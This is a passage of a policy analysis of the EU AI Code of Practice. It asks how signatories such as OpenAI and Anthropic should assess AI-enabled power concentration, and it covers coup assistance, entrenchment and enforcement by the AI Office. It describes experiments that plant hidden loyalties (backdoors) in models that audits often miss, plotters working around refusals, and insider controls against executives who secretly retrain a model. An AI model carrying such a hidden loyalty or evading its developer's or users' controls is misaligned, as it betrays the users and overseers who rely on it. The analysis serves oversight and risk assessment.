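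So an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty. A signatory can find out how weak by planting loyalties in copies of its own model and counting how many its auditors detect. If they miss most of the planted ones, the signatory should not rely on their failure to find a real one. Both experiments used models much smaller than frontier models, and results on a signatory's own model could be better or worse.

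### Estimating a risk that is hard to measure

The signatory must then model the risk by setting out the path from the model to the harm (Measure 3.3), and estimate the probability and severity of that harm (Measure 3.4). In Case B, the path might run from an executive's order through training, release and adoption by ministries to advice that favours the company. Separating these steps shows which ones evidence supports. Experiments show that training can instil a loyalty in a model and that audits often miss it, but no experiment can measure how likely a particular chief executive is to give the order.

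Nobody can measure some parts of this risk, so a provider might object that these steps are pointless. Hall points out that if the leader of an AI company could change the model at will, no test of the public version would reveal that power. EU member states have also had too few coups to give a useful base rate, and entrenchment depends on courts, parties and voters as much as on software.

The Code does not require a precise measurement, however. Under Measure 3.4, estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and one of its examples is a matrix with the entries "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Measuring even the specified risks takes a lot of judgement. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable experts may disagree about which benchmarks give the best evidence for each risk. The overall scores they calculated also fell by 14 to 37 points,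 depending on the model, when they used each model's worst answer to an item instead of its average. If such uncertainty were a reason not to estimate a risk, it would also excuse providers from much of the work on cyber offence and manipulation.

Even if a provider can estimate the risk, it can write "unlikely" with very little evidence, and an outsider will find it hard to prove the provider wrong. To address this, the Code requires state-of-the-art estimation methods. These hardly exist yet for power concentration, so the most useful thing a signatory can do is state its reasons and what evidence would change its estimate. For example, a later test could refute the claim "Unlikely, because our model cannot yet keep a complex plan on track."

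### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For each identified risk, Measure 4.1 normally requires the signatory to define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For biological weapons, a tier might describe how much the model helps a beginner. If tiers are not suitable and the risk is not one of the four specified risks, the signatory may instead define "other appropriate systemic risk acceptance criteria".

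The exception probably does not cover Case A, because planning is a capability and evaluators can test it. It fits Case B much better, since a model with a hidden loyalty need not be more capable than one without. The signatory could instead require its auditors to find nine out of ten planted test loyalties before accepting a clean result. Judging by the published experiments, few audit teams could meet that standard without access to the training data. For Case C, a criterion might limit how many of a government's decisions can depend on the model when no official can overrule it. The provider would need its customers' help to check this.

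A signatory that uses criteria other than tiers for power concentration also does not have to forecast when that risk will grow. Its Framework must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, but only for risks that have tiers.

Whichever criteria it uses, the signatory must justify them and add a safety margin for things such as weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people disable. It must also judge whether all the systemic risks together are acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if they are. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withholding it, and then repeat the assessment.

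Measure 5.1 gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and initially limiting access to vetted users. Limiting access would be plainly cautious for biological weapons, but it can make the risk of power concentration worse. Although it makes the model harder for plotters to use, it also gives the company and its chosen customers the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. A signatory that restricts a model should therefore consider which users it approves and whether they could check one another.

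### An illustration for Case A

The table illustrates what a complete assessment of coup assistance might contain. The Code has no example of this kind, and the numbers only show the form an assessment could take.

| Step | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario (2.2) | A defence minister who has lost an election in an EU member state plans with four officers to seize the capital. They use a commercial product built on the model in place of a planning staff, so that fewer people know of the plot, and try to get around its refusals. |
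| Evaluation (3.2) | Thirty teams of three people plan a seizure of power in a fictional country. Half use the model without its safeguards, and half use an older model and a search engine. Three experienced staffs of twelve plan without AI for comparison. Experts score the plans without knowing who wrote them. Separately, testers try to get the same help from the public version. |
| Estimate (3.4) | Without safeguards: "probability: unlikely" x "impact: extreme". With safeguards: "probability: very unlikely" x "impact: extreme". |
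| Criterion (4.1) | Tier 1: teams with the model clearly outperform the other small teams. Tier 2: they match the experienced staffs. The model has reached Tier 1 only. At Tier 1, the risk is acceptable if testers obtain substantial help from the public version in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. |
| Mitigation (5.1) | The provider trains the model to refuse operational help with illegal seizures of power, monitors for accounts whose requests add up to such a plan, and offers long-running planning agents only to vetted customers. |

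Unlike the published refusal tests, the evaluation compares what plotters could do with the model to what they could do without it. It is also expensive, and thirty teams may be too few to detect a small effect. Experts can judge whether a plan looks sound, but no one can safely test whether it would work. Using a fictional country makes the exercise less likely to produce a usable plan, but also less realistic.

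The limit of 1 in 100 gives little protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of success, plotters who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. So the criterion makes sense only together with monitoring that detects repeated attempts. A signatory that releases the model's parameters for anyone to download could not rely on refusals or monitoring, because users could remove the refusals and run the model where the signatory could not monitor it. It would have to base its decision on the estimate that assumes no safeguards.

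The signatory should also test whether the model refuses legitimate requests. A historian may want to know how a past coup succeeded, and a defence ministry may ask how to protect its chain of command. If the model refuses these requests, the safeguard could weaken the people who would have to stop a coup.

### Monitoring after release

Assessment continues after the model is on the market. Under Measure 3.5, signatories gather information on the model's behavior and effects. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, privacy-preserving logs and watching public forums for patterns of use. For coup assistance, the pattern across many conversations matters more than any single request. For entrenchment, a provider could track how many public bodies depend on its model and for which decisions, at least among its direct customers.

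Monitoring political requests is itself risky, because a provider that searches conversations for signs of a plot learns a good deal about its users' politics. A government might demand that information, and the monitoring could then help it find its opponents. Providers therefore have reason to look narrowly for operational planning and delete the rest, which would fit the Code's suggestion of privacy-preserving methods.

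Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model and to a corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are useful to someone investigating the company's own leaders. But the duty covers only the risks a signatory has identified, so one that hasn't identified power concentration doesn't have to offer access for studying it.

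### The shortcut for similar models

If a signatory's model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a risk, the signatory can skip some of this work for that risk, including arranging outside evaluations and giving outsiders free access after release. It still has to identify the risk and consider scenarios.

Appendix 2 sets three conditions for using the shortcut. The signatory must not foresee any materially different scenario for the new model than for the reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known differences between the models, or other reasonable grounds, that suggest a material increase in the risk. The shortcut is therefore useful mainly for smaller or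 cheaper models, and rarely for a company's new flagship.

For power concentration, the benchmark condition is currently hard to meet because the public tests measure willingness to help, not capability. The choice of reference model may also leave a gap, since it could be an older model that nobody has assessed for whether it could help with a coup. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the signatory knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

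The shortcut is least suitable for Case B, because two models can have identical scores even when only one has a hidden loyalty. The condition about "known differences" would exclude the disloyal model if the signatory's leaders applied it honestly, but those leaders planted the loyalty, and the staff who fill in the comparison may not know about it.

### Security against the company's own leaders

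Signatories must take some precautions against Case B whether or not they have identified power concentration as a systemic risk. Commitment 6 requires them to protect their models against insider threats, which in the European Commission's text include hostile operations by senior management. Appendix 4 lists background checks on staff who might gain access to unreleased model parameters, limits on how many people have direct access, periodic integrity testing of personnel, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

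These rules would make it harder for one executive to change a model in secret. It is less clear how far they apply when the executive acts through the company's normal procedures. Commitment 6 covers risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft", and a chief executive who orders a change in training may have all the authority that the company's rules require. But Appendix 4.4 aims to reduce sabotage of training as well as theft, and it would make little sense to name senior managers as a threat if their rank made any order harmless. The better reading is that a signatory must guard against leaders who secretly turn a model against its users, even if those leaders are allowed to access it.

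But Commitment 6, which protects models against tampering, does not require anyone to audit the finished model for a loyalty that is already there. It requires independent security reviews only where the company's own expertise is inadequate, so a company with a strong security team can review its own security. The commitment also exempts models less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, and it stops applying to a model once the company publishes that model's parameters.

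A signatory that identifies hidden loyalty as a systemic risk must also develop scenarios about its own executives and bring in evaluators from outside the company. These steps give much better protection, but they depend on the signatory's decision to identify the risk, which those executives can influence.

### The incentive to leave the risk out

The difference in workload gives every signatory a reason not to identify power concentration, even those with nothing to hide. A signatory that identifies it must pay for new tests, find outside evaluators in a field that barely exists, and defend a risk threshold, possibly without any other company having set one. If the results are bad, the company will have a written record that its model could help someone overthrow a government, and it may have to delay a product while its competitors release theirs.

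A provider also has reasons to include the risk. Some of the work on cyber offence and manipulation will also serve for Case A, and a company that has tested its model is better placed if something goes wrong. Leaving the risk out may also turn out to be a mistake under Article 55. But these benefits are distant and uncertain, while the burdens come before release. A signatory that leaves the risk out has to describe how it searched for risks and be able to explain its decision if the AI Office asks, which may take only a few paragraphs.

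## What the signatories have done so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, so they have agreed to search for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies. Neither company treats power concentration as a separate risk in its main public safety framework or explains there why it left it out. It is harder to tell whether they considered it.

### Who has signed

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has made the same commitment as OpenAI to look for further risks.

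Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are not on the list. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, and that Meta had already refused, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. Meta is still subject to the general duty in Article 55 if it sells a model in the systemic-risk class in the EU.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies look for further systemic risks, because many signatories are small firms that the safety chapter probably does not cover. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories besides xAI, and only the smaller names on the list have changed since then.

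The European Commission's July 2025 notice, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, describes a signature as a signal of "intent to adhere" and says the Commission's enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. The AI Office can therefore ask OpenAI how it carried out the open-ended step.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the Framework that the Code requires the company to have. It also serves as OpenAI's framework under California's frontier AI law. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May 2026 and said that its older Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

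OpenAI describes its search for systemic risks only briefly. It says it has "a variety of structured processes" for this, including a holistic assessment of whether frontier capabilities create a risk of severe harm. It uses its own research and, where appropriate, feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies, the European Commission and other government agencies. It says its definition of systemic risk "currently addresses" cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are the four specified risks. OpenAI does not say which other risks it considered, what criteria it applied to them or why it rejected any.

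There is some reason to doubt that the search produced this list. OpenAI also used a holistic assessment in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 to decide which capabilities to track or study further. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes the inputs to that assessment in almost the same words as the newer framework does, but the resulting categories were different. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and kept others, such as long-range autonomy, for further research. OpenAI most likely copied the four risks in the newer list from the Code, as it had to, so the list does not show whether it looked for a fifth.

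OpenAI's definition of systemic risk might also lead its staff to overlook power concentration. The definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses from a single incident. A bloodless coup could fall below both figures, and entrenchment is not a single incident. OpenAI does not present the figures as a minimum, and it says elsewhere in the framework that "systemic" also covers the AI Act's meaning. But a team that used the figures as a working test would probably identify risks from weapons and cyber-attacks more easily than threats to constitutional government.

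#### Democratic processes under another heading

OpenAI does mention democracy in its entry on harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and campaigns to "undermine democratic processes". Like the Code's entry on manipulation, the entry leaves out planning a coup.

OpenAI has made little progress even on manipulation. For each of the other three risks, it estimates the probability and severity of harm and sets out three capability tiers. It sets out no tiers for manipulation, which it calls exploratory, and says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing a model beforehand.

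That is a reasonable view of influence operations, many of which become visible only when a model is in use. However, manipulation is one of the Code's four specified systemic risks, so OpenAI must still estimate the risk and define capability tiers for it. If OpenAI has trouble assessing a political risk that it is required to assess, it seems unlikely to assess another voluntarily.

#### Hidden loyalties and internal use

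OpenAI's description of loss of control fits a hidden loyalty somewhat better than the Code's does, because it includes a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user". A model that secretly passed a ministry's papers to its developer would arguably fit this description, since the ministry is a user. But OpenAI bases its tiers on how autonomous and deceptive a model is, not on whose interests the deception serves.

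The framework is less helpful if a company's own leaders are the danger. OpenAI applies it to released models and "in some cases" to models used internally, where the concern is that someone or something circumvents oversight mechanisms. An executive who openly used an unreleased model to gain political influence might not be circumventing those mechanisms. On insider threats, OpenAI says it screens and trains employees and contractors and monitors for anomalous activity. Unlike the Code's glossary, it does not single out senior management, but it does require several people to approve access to unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves).

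#### The July 2026 account

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin to enforce the duties, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, an account of how its practices fit the EU's rules. The company says its two frameworks help turn principles into practical decisions about risk assessment, safeguards and reporting. The account does not discuss how OpenAI looks for risks beyond the four.

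Its main example is cybersecurity. Under a European action plan that began in May 2026, OpenAI has worked with EU and national cyber agencies, private companies and operators of critical infrastructure to give them its most advanced cyber models. This is a sensible way to help defenders, but it also means that a company chooses which public bodies receive unusually strong tools. An assessment of power concentration would cover who oversees those bodies and whether anyone else has comparable access. OpenAI treats the programme only as a cybersecurity matter.

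OpenAI could add power concentration later without changing its procedure. It has committed to reviewing the *Frontier Governance Framework* at least once every 12 months and says it will consider changes in regulatory guidance and industry practice. If the AI Office published a short note on power concentration, OpenAI would therefore have to consider it at the next review.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) is harder to compare with the Code because Anthropic wrote it as a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic says the policy may meet some regulatory requirements but is not meant to be comprehensive. The company says it will use separate documents where the law requires more.

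When Anthropic announced its support for the Code, it said that the frameworks the Code requires build on this policy. But the policy cannot be the whole of Anthropic's Framework, because its capability thresholds do not cover cyber offence or harmful manipulation as risks in their own right. For California's law, Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. Neither document is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic has told the AI Office about other risks.

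The *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for AI that can automate research in important fields. None covers a person or group using AI to take power.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to covering power concentration. It concerns fields in which fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. That phrase usually refers to relations between states, so the threshold would cover a state that suddenly gained a large military advantage, but it would poorly fit a government that used AI to escape oversight by its own courts. For now, Anthropic evaluates its models only on AI research, because it expects them to be strongest there and finds that field easier to assess.

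#### Controls that reach the chief executive

Anthropic addresses Case B more directly in the safeguards it recommends for this threshold. A developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use its models to do much more catastrophic harm. Anthropic says this will probably require controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". It also recommends that the developer show that nobody has deliberately or inadvertently trained dangerous goals into its models, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own.

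These are close to what Forethought asked for in its paper on AI-enabled coups. They are also a change of direction for Anthropic, which revised its policy in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders from the scope of the security standard that then applied to its more dangerous models (Anthropic, 2026).

But Anthropic presents the controls as recommendations for the whole industry and says that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Its own, narrower plan is to keep central logs of all critical AI-development activities and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders and for training that departs from the constitution, its public statement of how its Claude models should behave. A chief executive who ordered a hidden loyalty to be trained into a model would have to keep the order out of those logs or control whoever reads the search results.

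Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy also together make the final decision on whether each of the company's regular Risk Reports is adequate. The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. The trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers, and it can request an external review itself. These checks would make it harder to hide a risk that is already in the report, but they would help less with a risk that nobody had written down.

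#### Choosing which threats to assess

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each must state the company's criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess. This is more than OpenAI promises in its framework. A reader could apply the criteria to power concentration and judge whether Anthropic had applied them consistently.

It would still not be the explanation the Code's procedure calls for. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A coup in one medium-sized EU country could be a systemic risk under the AI Act without destabilising global systems. A good reason for leaving such a coup out of a Risk Report may therefore not justify leaving it out of Anthropic's assessment under the Code.

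GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also points out that the new reports and plans increase transparency but rely largely on the company's own account. This reliance matters more for the choice of risks than for test results, because an outside laboratory can repeat a test but cannot reconstruct an internal discussion about what to test for.

### METR's sample framework

A company that did not know how to write up the open-ended step could have started from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR wrote the draft from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code's safety chapter, and released it for anyone to use.

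In the version of 13 August 2025, the developer reviews risks to public health, public safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. METR's examples included "concentration of power" and risks to critical infrastructure, freedom of expression, non-human welfare and economic security. The version of 18 November 2025 keeps the review but removes the examples, without explaining why. METR may have wanted a shorter text, and companies remain bound by the Code's own list, but a company that copied the November version would no longer see power concentration mentioned at this step.

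METR covers the later steps more fully than OpenAI does. Under METR's approach, the developer always selects the four specified risks. It selects others based on whether they stem from advanced capabilities, could have a significant impact at scale and could spread across the value chain. It also considers how fast a risk develops, how hard it is to remedy, whether it could trigger other harms, and whether a few actors could cause great damage. These criteria closely follow the Code's appendices, and coup assistance would rate highly on most of them.

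In November, METR added a criterion from California's law: whether the conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. OpenAI uses the same four crimes in its description of loss of control. Treason and insurrection are not among them. The criterion is harmless as one consideration among several, but it shows how a company that wants one framework for both California and the EU can end up paying more attention to ordinary crimes than to crimes against the constitution.

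Under METR's sample, the developer describes in its model cards "the specific risks considered and reasons for including or excluding them". This is the sample's most useful provision for power concentration, because readers could find out whether a company that adopted it had excluded that risk, and why. OpenAI makes no such promise in its framework.

In a footnote to the August version, METR also suggested that wide outside access to a model's AI research abilities might help counter concentration of power. Forethought worries about the opposite, exclusive access.

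METR says in the November version that it does not believe its sample is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that the text might not comply fully with the Code. In August, METR had left the tier for harmful manipulation blank, and OpenAI still has no tiers for that risk.

### The three documents compared

The table shows METR's sample alongside the two companies' documents. METR is not a signatory, and its column shows what a company could have written.

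| | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, 28 May 2026 | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, 8 July 2026 | METR, sample framework, 18 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a process for finding risks beyond the Code's four? | Yes, in general terms and without selection criteria | Partly; Risk Reports must state the criteria for choosing catastrophic risks | Yes, with selection criteria |
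| Does it mention power concentration, coups or democratic processes? | Democratic processes and elections, under manipulation | "Global balance of power", under automated research | Power concentration was an example in August 2025, but not in the November review step |
| What happened to power concentration? | Not mentioned | Not one of the thresholds | Left to the developer |
| What reason is given? | None | None in the thresholds; legal duties go into separate documents | The developer gives its reasons in model cards |

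The table does not support a conclusion about Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral or xAI. Each company writes its own framework, so OpenAI's omission is not evidence that the others made the same one.

### Rules about how models should behave

Both companies also publish rules for their models' behaviour, which deal with power concentration much more directly than their risk frameworks do. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, lists a few things that Claude must never do, including helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power even when the request comes from Anthropic.

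OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it describes in its July 2026 account as a window into how it shapes its models' behaviour. The late-2025 text is less direct about coups, and its wording fits entrenchment better. In it, OpenAI commits to not letting its models be used for persecution or mass surveillance, or to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes.

Such a rule is valuable, and Forethought recommended that developers adopt one. But it is a mitigation for a risk that a signatory has already identified and analysed. It would not by itself answer Appendix 1.1, though a company might cite it that way.

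Even with the rule in place, a signatory needs evaluations to learn how often the model follows it, how much help plotters would get if they found a way around it, and what they could do with a stolen copy that no longer refuses. Hall's tests show how much a model's behaviour can depend on the form of a request.

A written rule gives even less protection against a hidden loyalty, because the people who plant the loyalty can train the model to break the rule in secret without changing the published text. Auditors can still compare the training with the text. Anthropic plans to do this by searching its development logs for training that departs from the constitution.

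The rules also weaken one excuse for leaving power concentration off the candidate list. A company that forbids its model to help with an illegitimate seizure of power has evidently thought of the possibility, and presumably considers it realistic enough to need a rule. It may still conclude that the risk isn't systemic, perhaps because present models would add too little to a plot. But it can hardly claim that nobody thought of the risk, or that the risk could not stem from its model. This argument applies most strongly to Anthropic, whose rule is more explicit.

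### Independent comparisons

Outside researchers have compared the companies' frameworks several times, but mostly before the newest versions came out. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* compared the Code's requirements with the practices of eight developers. It used Google DeepMind's framework of 22 September 2025, xAI's of 20 August and Meta's of 14 July. For Anthropic, it used version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a policy the company completely rewrote in February 2026. For OpenAI, it used the Preparedness Framework because the *Frontier Governance Framework* did not yet exist.

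The Future of Life Institute's companion comparison of how companies identify risks lists Google DeepMind's domains as misuse (CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation), machine-learning research and development, and, on an exploratory basis, misalignment. The list does not include power concentration. This is limited evidence about Google's work under the Code, because a company can consider a risk when searching for risks without making it a permanent category.

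In July 2025, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues) compared company practices with the safety measures in the Code's third draft. That draft did not yet mention concentration of power, so the comparison could not test whether companies had responded to the final text.

Comparing companies with each other can also miss a risk that nearly all of them omit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) describes what the policies of 12 companies share, which is useful for finding out what has become normal but would not reveal such an omission. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for regulation, including the EU's, so an omission that most companies share can carry over into the law.

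*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in February 2026, is the most critical of these reviews and is broader than the others, covering each stage of risk management, including identification. It finds that the safety practices emerging at frontier companies often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it. It also finds a lack of stable scientific consensus, which is a fair point in the companies' defence, since they have no accepted method for deciding whether a model makes a coup more likely.

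### What the public documents cannot show

The full record of a signatory's assessment goes to the AI Office. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk by Siméon Campos, describes Model Reports as essentially system cards, the public reports in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI says in its framework that it records its results in a Model Report and also publishes details in system cards or other reports, but it does not say that the published details will match the Model Report.

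OpenAI's public documents don't show whether its staff never listed power concentration as a possible risk or spent weeks on it and concluded that it was not systemic. OpenAI would probably have broken its commitment under the Code only in the first case. The company is less likely to have identified the risk and assessed it in full without telling the public, because it says in its framework that its definition currently addresses four categories.

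Anthropic's case is less certain because it puts legal requirements that go beyond its policy into separate documents. It could have identified power concentration in its Framework for the AI Office without mentioning it in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Its constitution makes this somewhat more plausible, but a rule for Claude is not evidence that anyone at Anthropic has estimated the probability of a coup.

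Companies have good reasons to keep some of this material private. A detailed evaluation of how well a model plans a seizure of power could help people planning one, and a report on weaknesses in internal controls could help a disloyal employee. These reasons apply much less to the result of the identification step. A company could state publicly in one sentence that it considered power concentration and found it not to be systemic, and give its main reason, without helping an attacker.

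## Who can challenge a provider that leaves power concentration out

The AI Office is in the best position to challenge an omission, because signatories must send it non-public documents that describe how they searched for risks. The Code is less clear about whether signatories must also explain why they rejected a particular risk.

### What the AI Office gets to read

Under Measure 7.3 of the European Commission's text, a Model Report must describe the signatory's "systemic risk identification process" for the types of risk in Appendix 1.1. A signatory could meet this requirement with a page on who took part, what they read and which criteria they applied. The measure also requires a justification for the systemic risks the signatory identified, but not for the candidate risks it dropped.

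The AI Office could still argue that the report should include reasons. Measure 7.3 covers the results of the identification step "and any information relevant to understanding them", and the items it lists are only a minimum. If a report names only the four specified risks, it is hard to understand without knowing whether the provider considered power concentration and why it ruled it out. The provider would reply that the Code ties the level of detail to the size of the risk, so a risk it found not to be systemic needs little space. The AI Office's argument seems stronger for the dozen or so examples the Code names than for other ideas raised in a workshop.

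Measure 10.1, on record-keeping, has a similar gap. It requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions, but mentions "justifications" only for their choice of methods. A note that read "power concentration: not systemic" would record the decision without explaining it, but it would be poor evidence that the signatory followed the Code, because Measure 2.1 requires signatories to base that decision on an analysis. So a signatory probably doesn't have to volunteer its reasons, but it must be able to produce them if the AI Office asks. The Code's ten-year retention period clearly covers the technical documentation, but it is less clear whether it covers records of these decisions.

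The AI Office may not learn how a company looked for risks until its model has been on sale for three weeks. Signatories must provide the Model Report by the time they release the model, but they can delay it by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith. In the meantime they must explain why they are going ahead with the release in an interim report, which need not describe how they identified risks.

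Signatories may redact the report only where national security laws that apply to them require it (Measure 7.7). That exception could matter in Case C, where an incumbent entrenches itself. The report must describe how customers have used the model, but a government using the model to entrench itself might classify the contract and oblige the provider to remove that description.

Under Measure 7.1, the signatory must set out in its report the principles its model should follow and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. If a company's rules forbid the model to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, the AI Office will see the rule there and can ask why the report leaves out the risk.

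The company also has to revisit its decision. It must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months, and sooner if, for example, their use changes materially or better evaluation methods appear. For each update, the company must repeat the whole process, including risk identification, though it can reuse work that is still appropriate. A researcher who published a convincing test of coup planning could therefore give signatories a reason to reconsider.

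The public gets much less, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and lets them remove sensitive commercial information. A Model Report's summary includes a high-level account of the results, but it need not mention a risk the signatory rejected, so an outsider who suspects an omission usually cannot confirm it.

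### Who else can raise the matter

Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2) that the model's provider has broken the Act. According to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, such a complaint can give the AI Office a factual basis for an inquiry but does not decide liability. A software firm that supplies ministries might be the first to notice that a model gives slanted advice, so complaints are useful against the hidden loyalty in Case B. They are less useful against entrenchment, because the firm profits from the contracts and has less reason to complain.

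The provider's own staff know more than its customers do. The chairs of the safety chapter asked the Commission in 2025 for a dedicated whistleblowing channel, and the AI Office now has one. If an executive ordered a strange change in training, an engineer who saw this could use the channel to report it without going through that executive. The AI Office has also launched a general complaint tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities.

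Independent scientists have a more formal role. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Scientific Panel, which advises on general-purpose models, has 60 experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. A gap in a company's list of risks would probably not be concrete enough, but a test showing that the model was better at planning a coup than earlier models might be.

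### The powers in force since August 2026

The Commission has escalating powers. Article 91 lets it request documents and information, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, and Article 93 lets it ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

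An information request is the Commission's mildest enforcement step, but it would be more effective against an omission than that suggests. A company that never considered power concentration can leave it out of the Model Report without saying anything false. Once the Commission asks directly, the company has to admit that it did no analysis or claim that it did one, and a misleading answer can lead to a fine. Refusing a request or blocking an evaluation can also lead to a fine, according to Elisabetta Righini, a Sidley Austin lawyer quoted by The Next Web.

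Evaluation is the power best suited to addressing the risk of coup assistance, because the AI Office could test a model for this risk when the provider has not. It may do so if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the news site Heise, reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. Before the Commission had these powers, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months until the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web.

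Article 93, as adopted in 2024, gives the Commission no obvious power to order a provider simply to assess a risk it skipped. It lets the Commission request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and representatives, but does not mention Article 55 in that provision. The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It would otherwise have to find a danger itself, fine the provider for infringing Article 55, or persuade the provider to assess the risk.

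The AI Office also has limited staff for such work. According to Fortune (2026), it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small office will reasonably prioritize a model that has broken into another company's servers over a risk assessment that leaves out power concentration.

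### Dialogues, and the first requests

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers "a first tool of choice", and says the AI Office may use its formal powers where these dialogues are not sufficient. The AI Office has held them since the duties began to apply in August 2025. They suit an omission well, because an official can ask a provider how it handled power concentration without accusing it of anything. But outsiders do not learn whether the question came up or what the provider said.

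The Commission sent its first formal requests in the last week of August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. The later date cannot be right for all of them, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on the requests on 26 August. The confusion may come from a LinkedIn post about them by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, on the weekend of 29 August.

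The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, which it did not name. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* suggests this figure applies to the questions about copyright. A smaller group, developers of the most advanced models, received questions about safety. Virkkunen said the Commission had not asked every provider, because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months.

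The Commission's safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. None of the published accounts mentions a question about identifying risks. But Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, which includes the duty to assess risks, so one of these may have covered risk identification.

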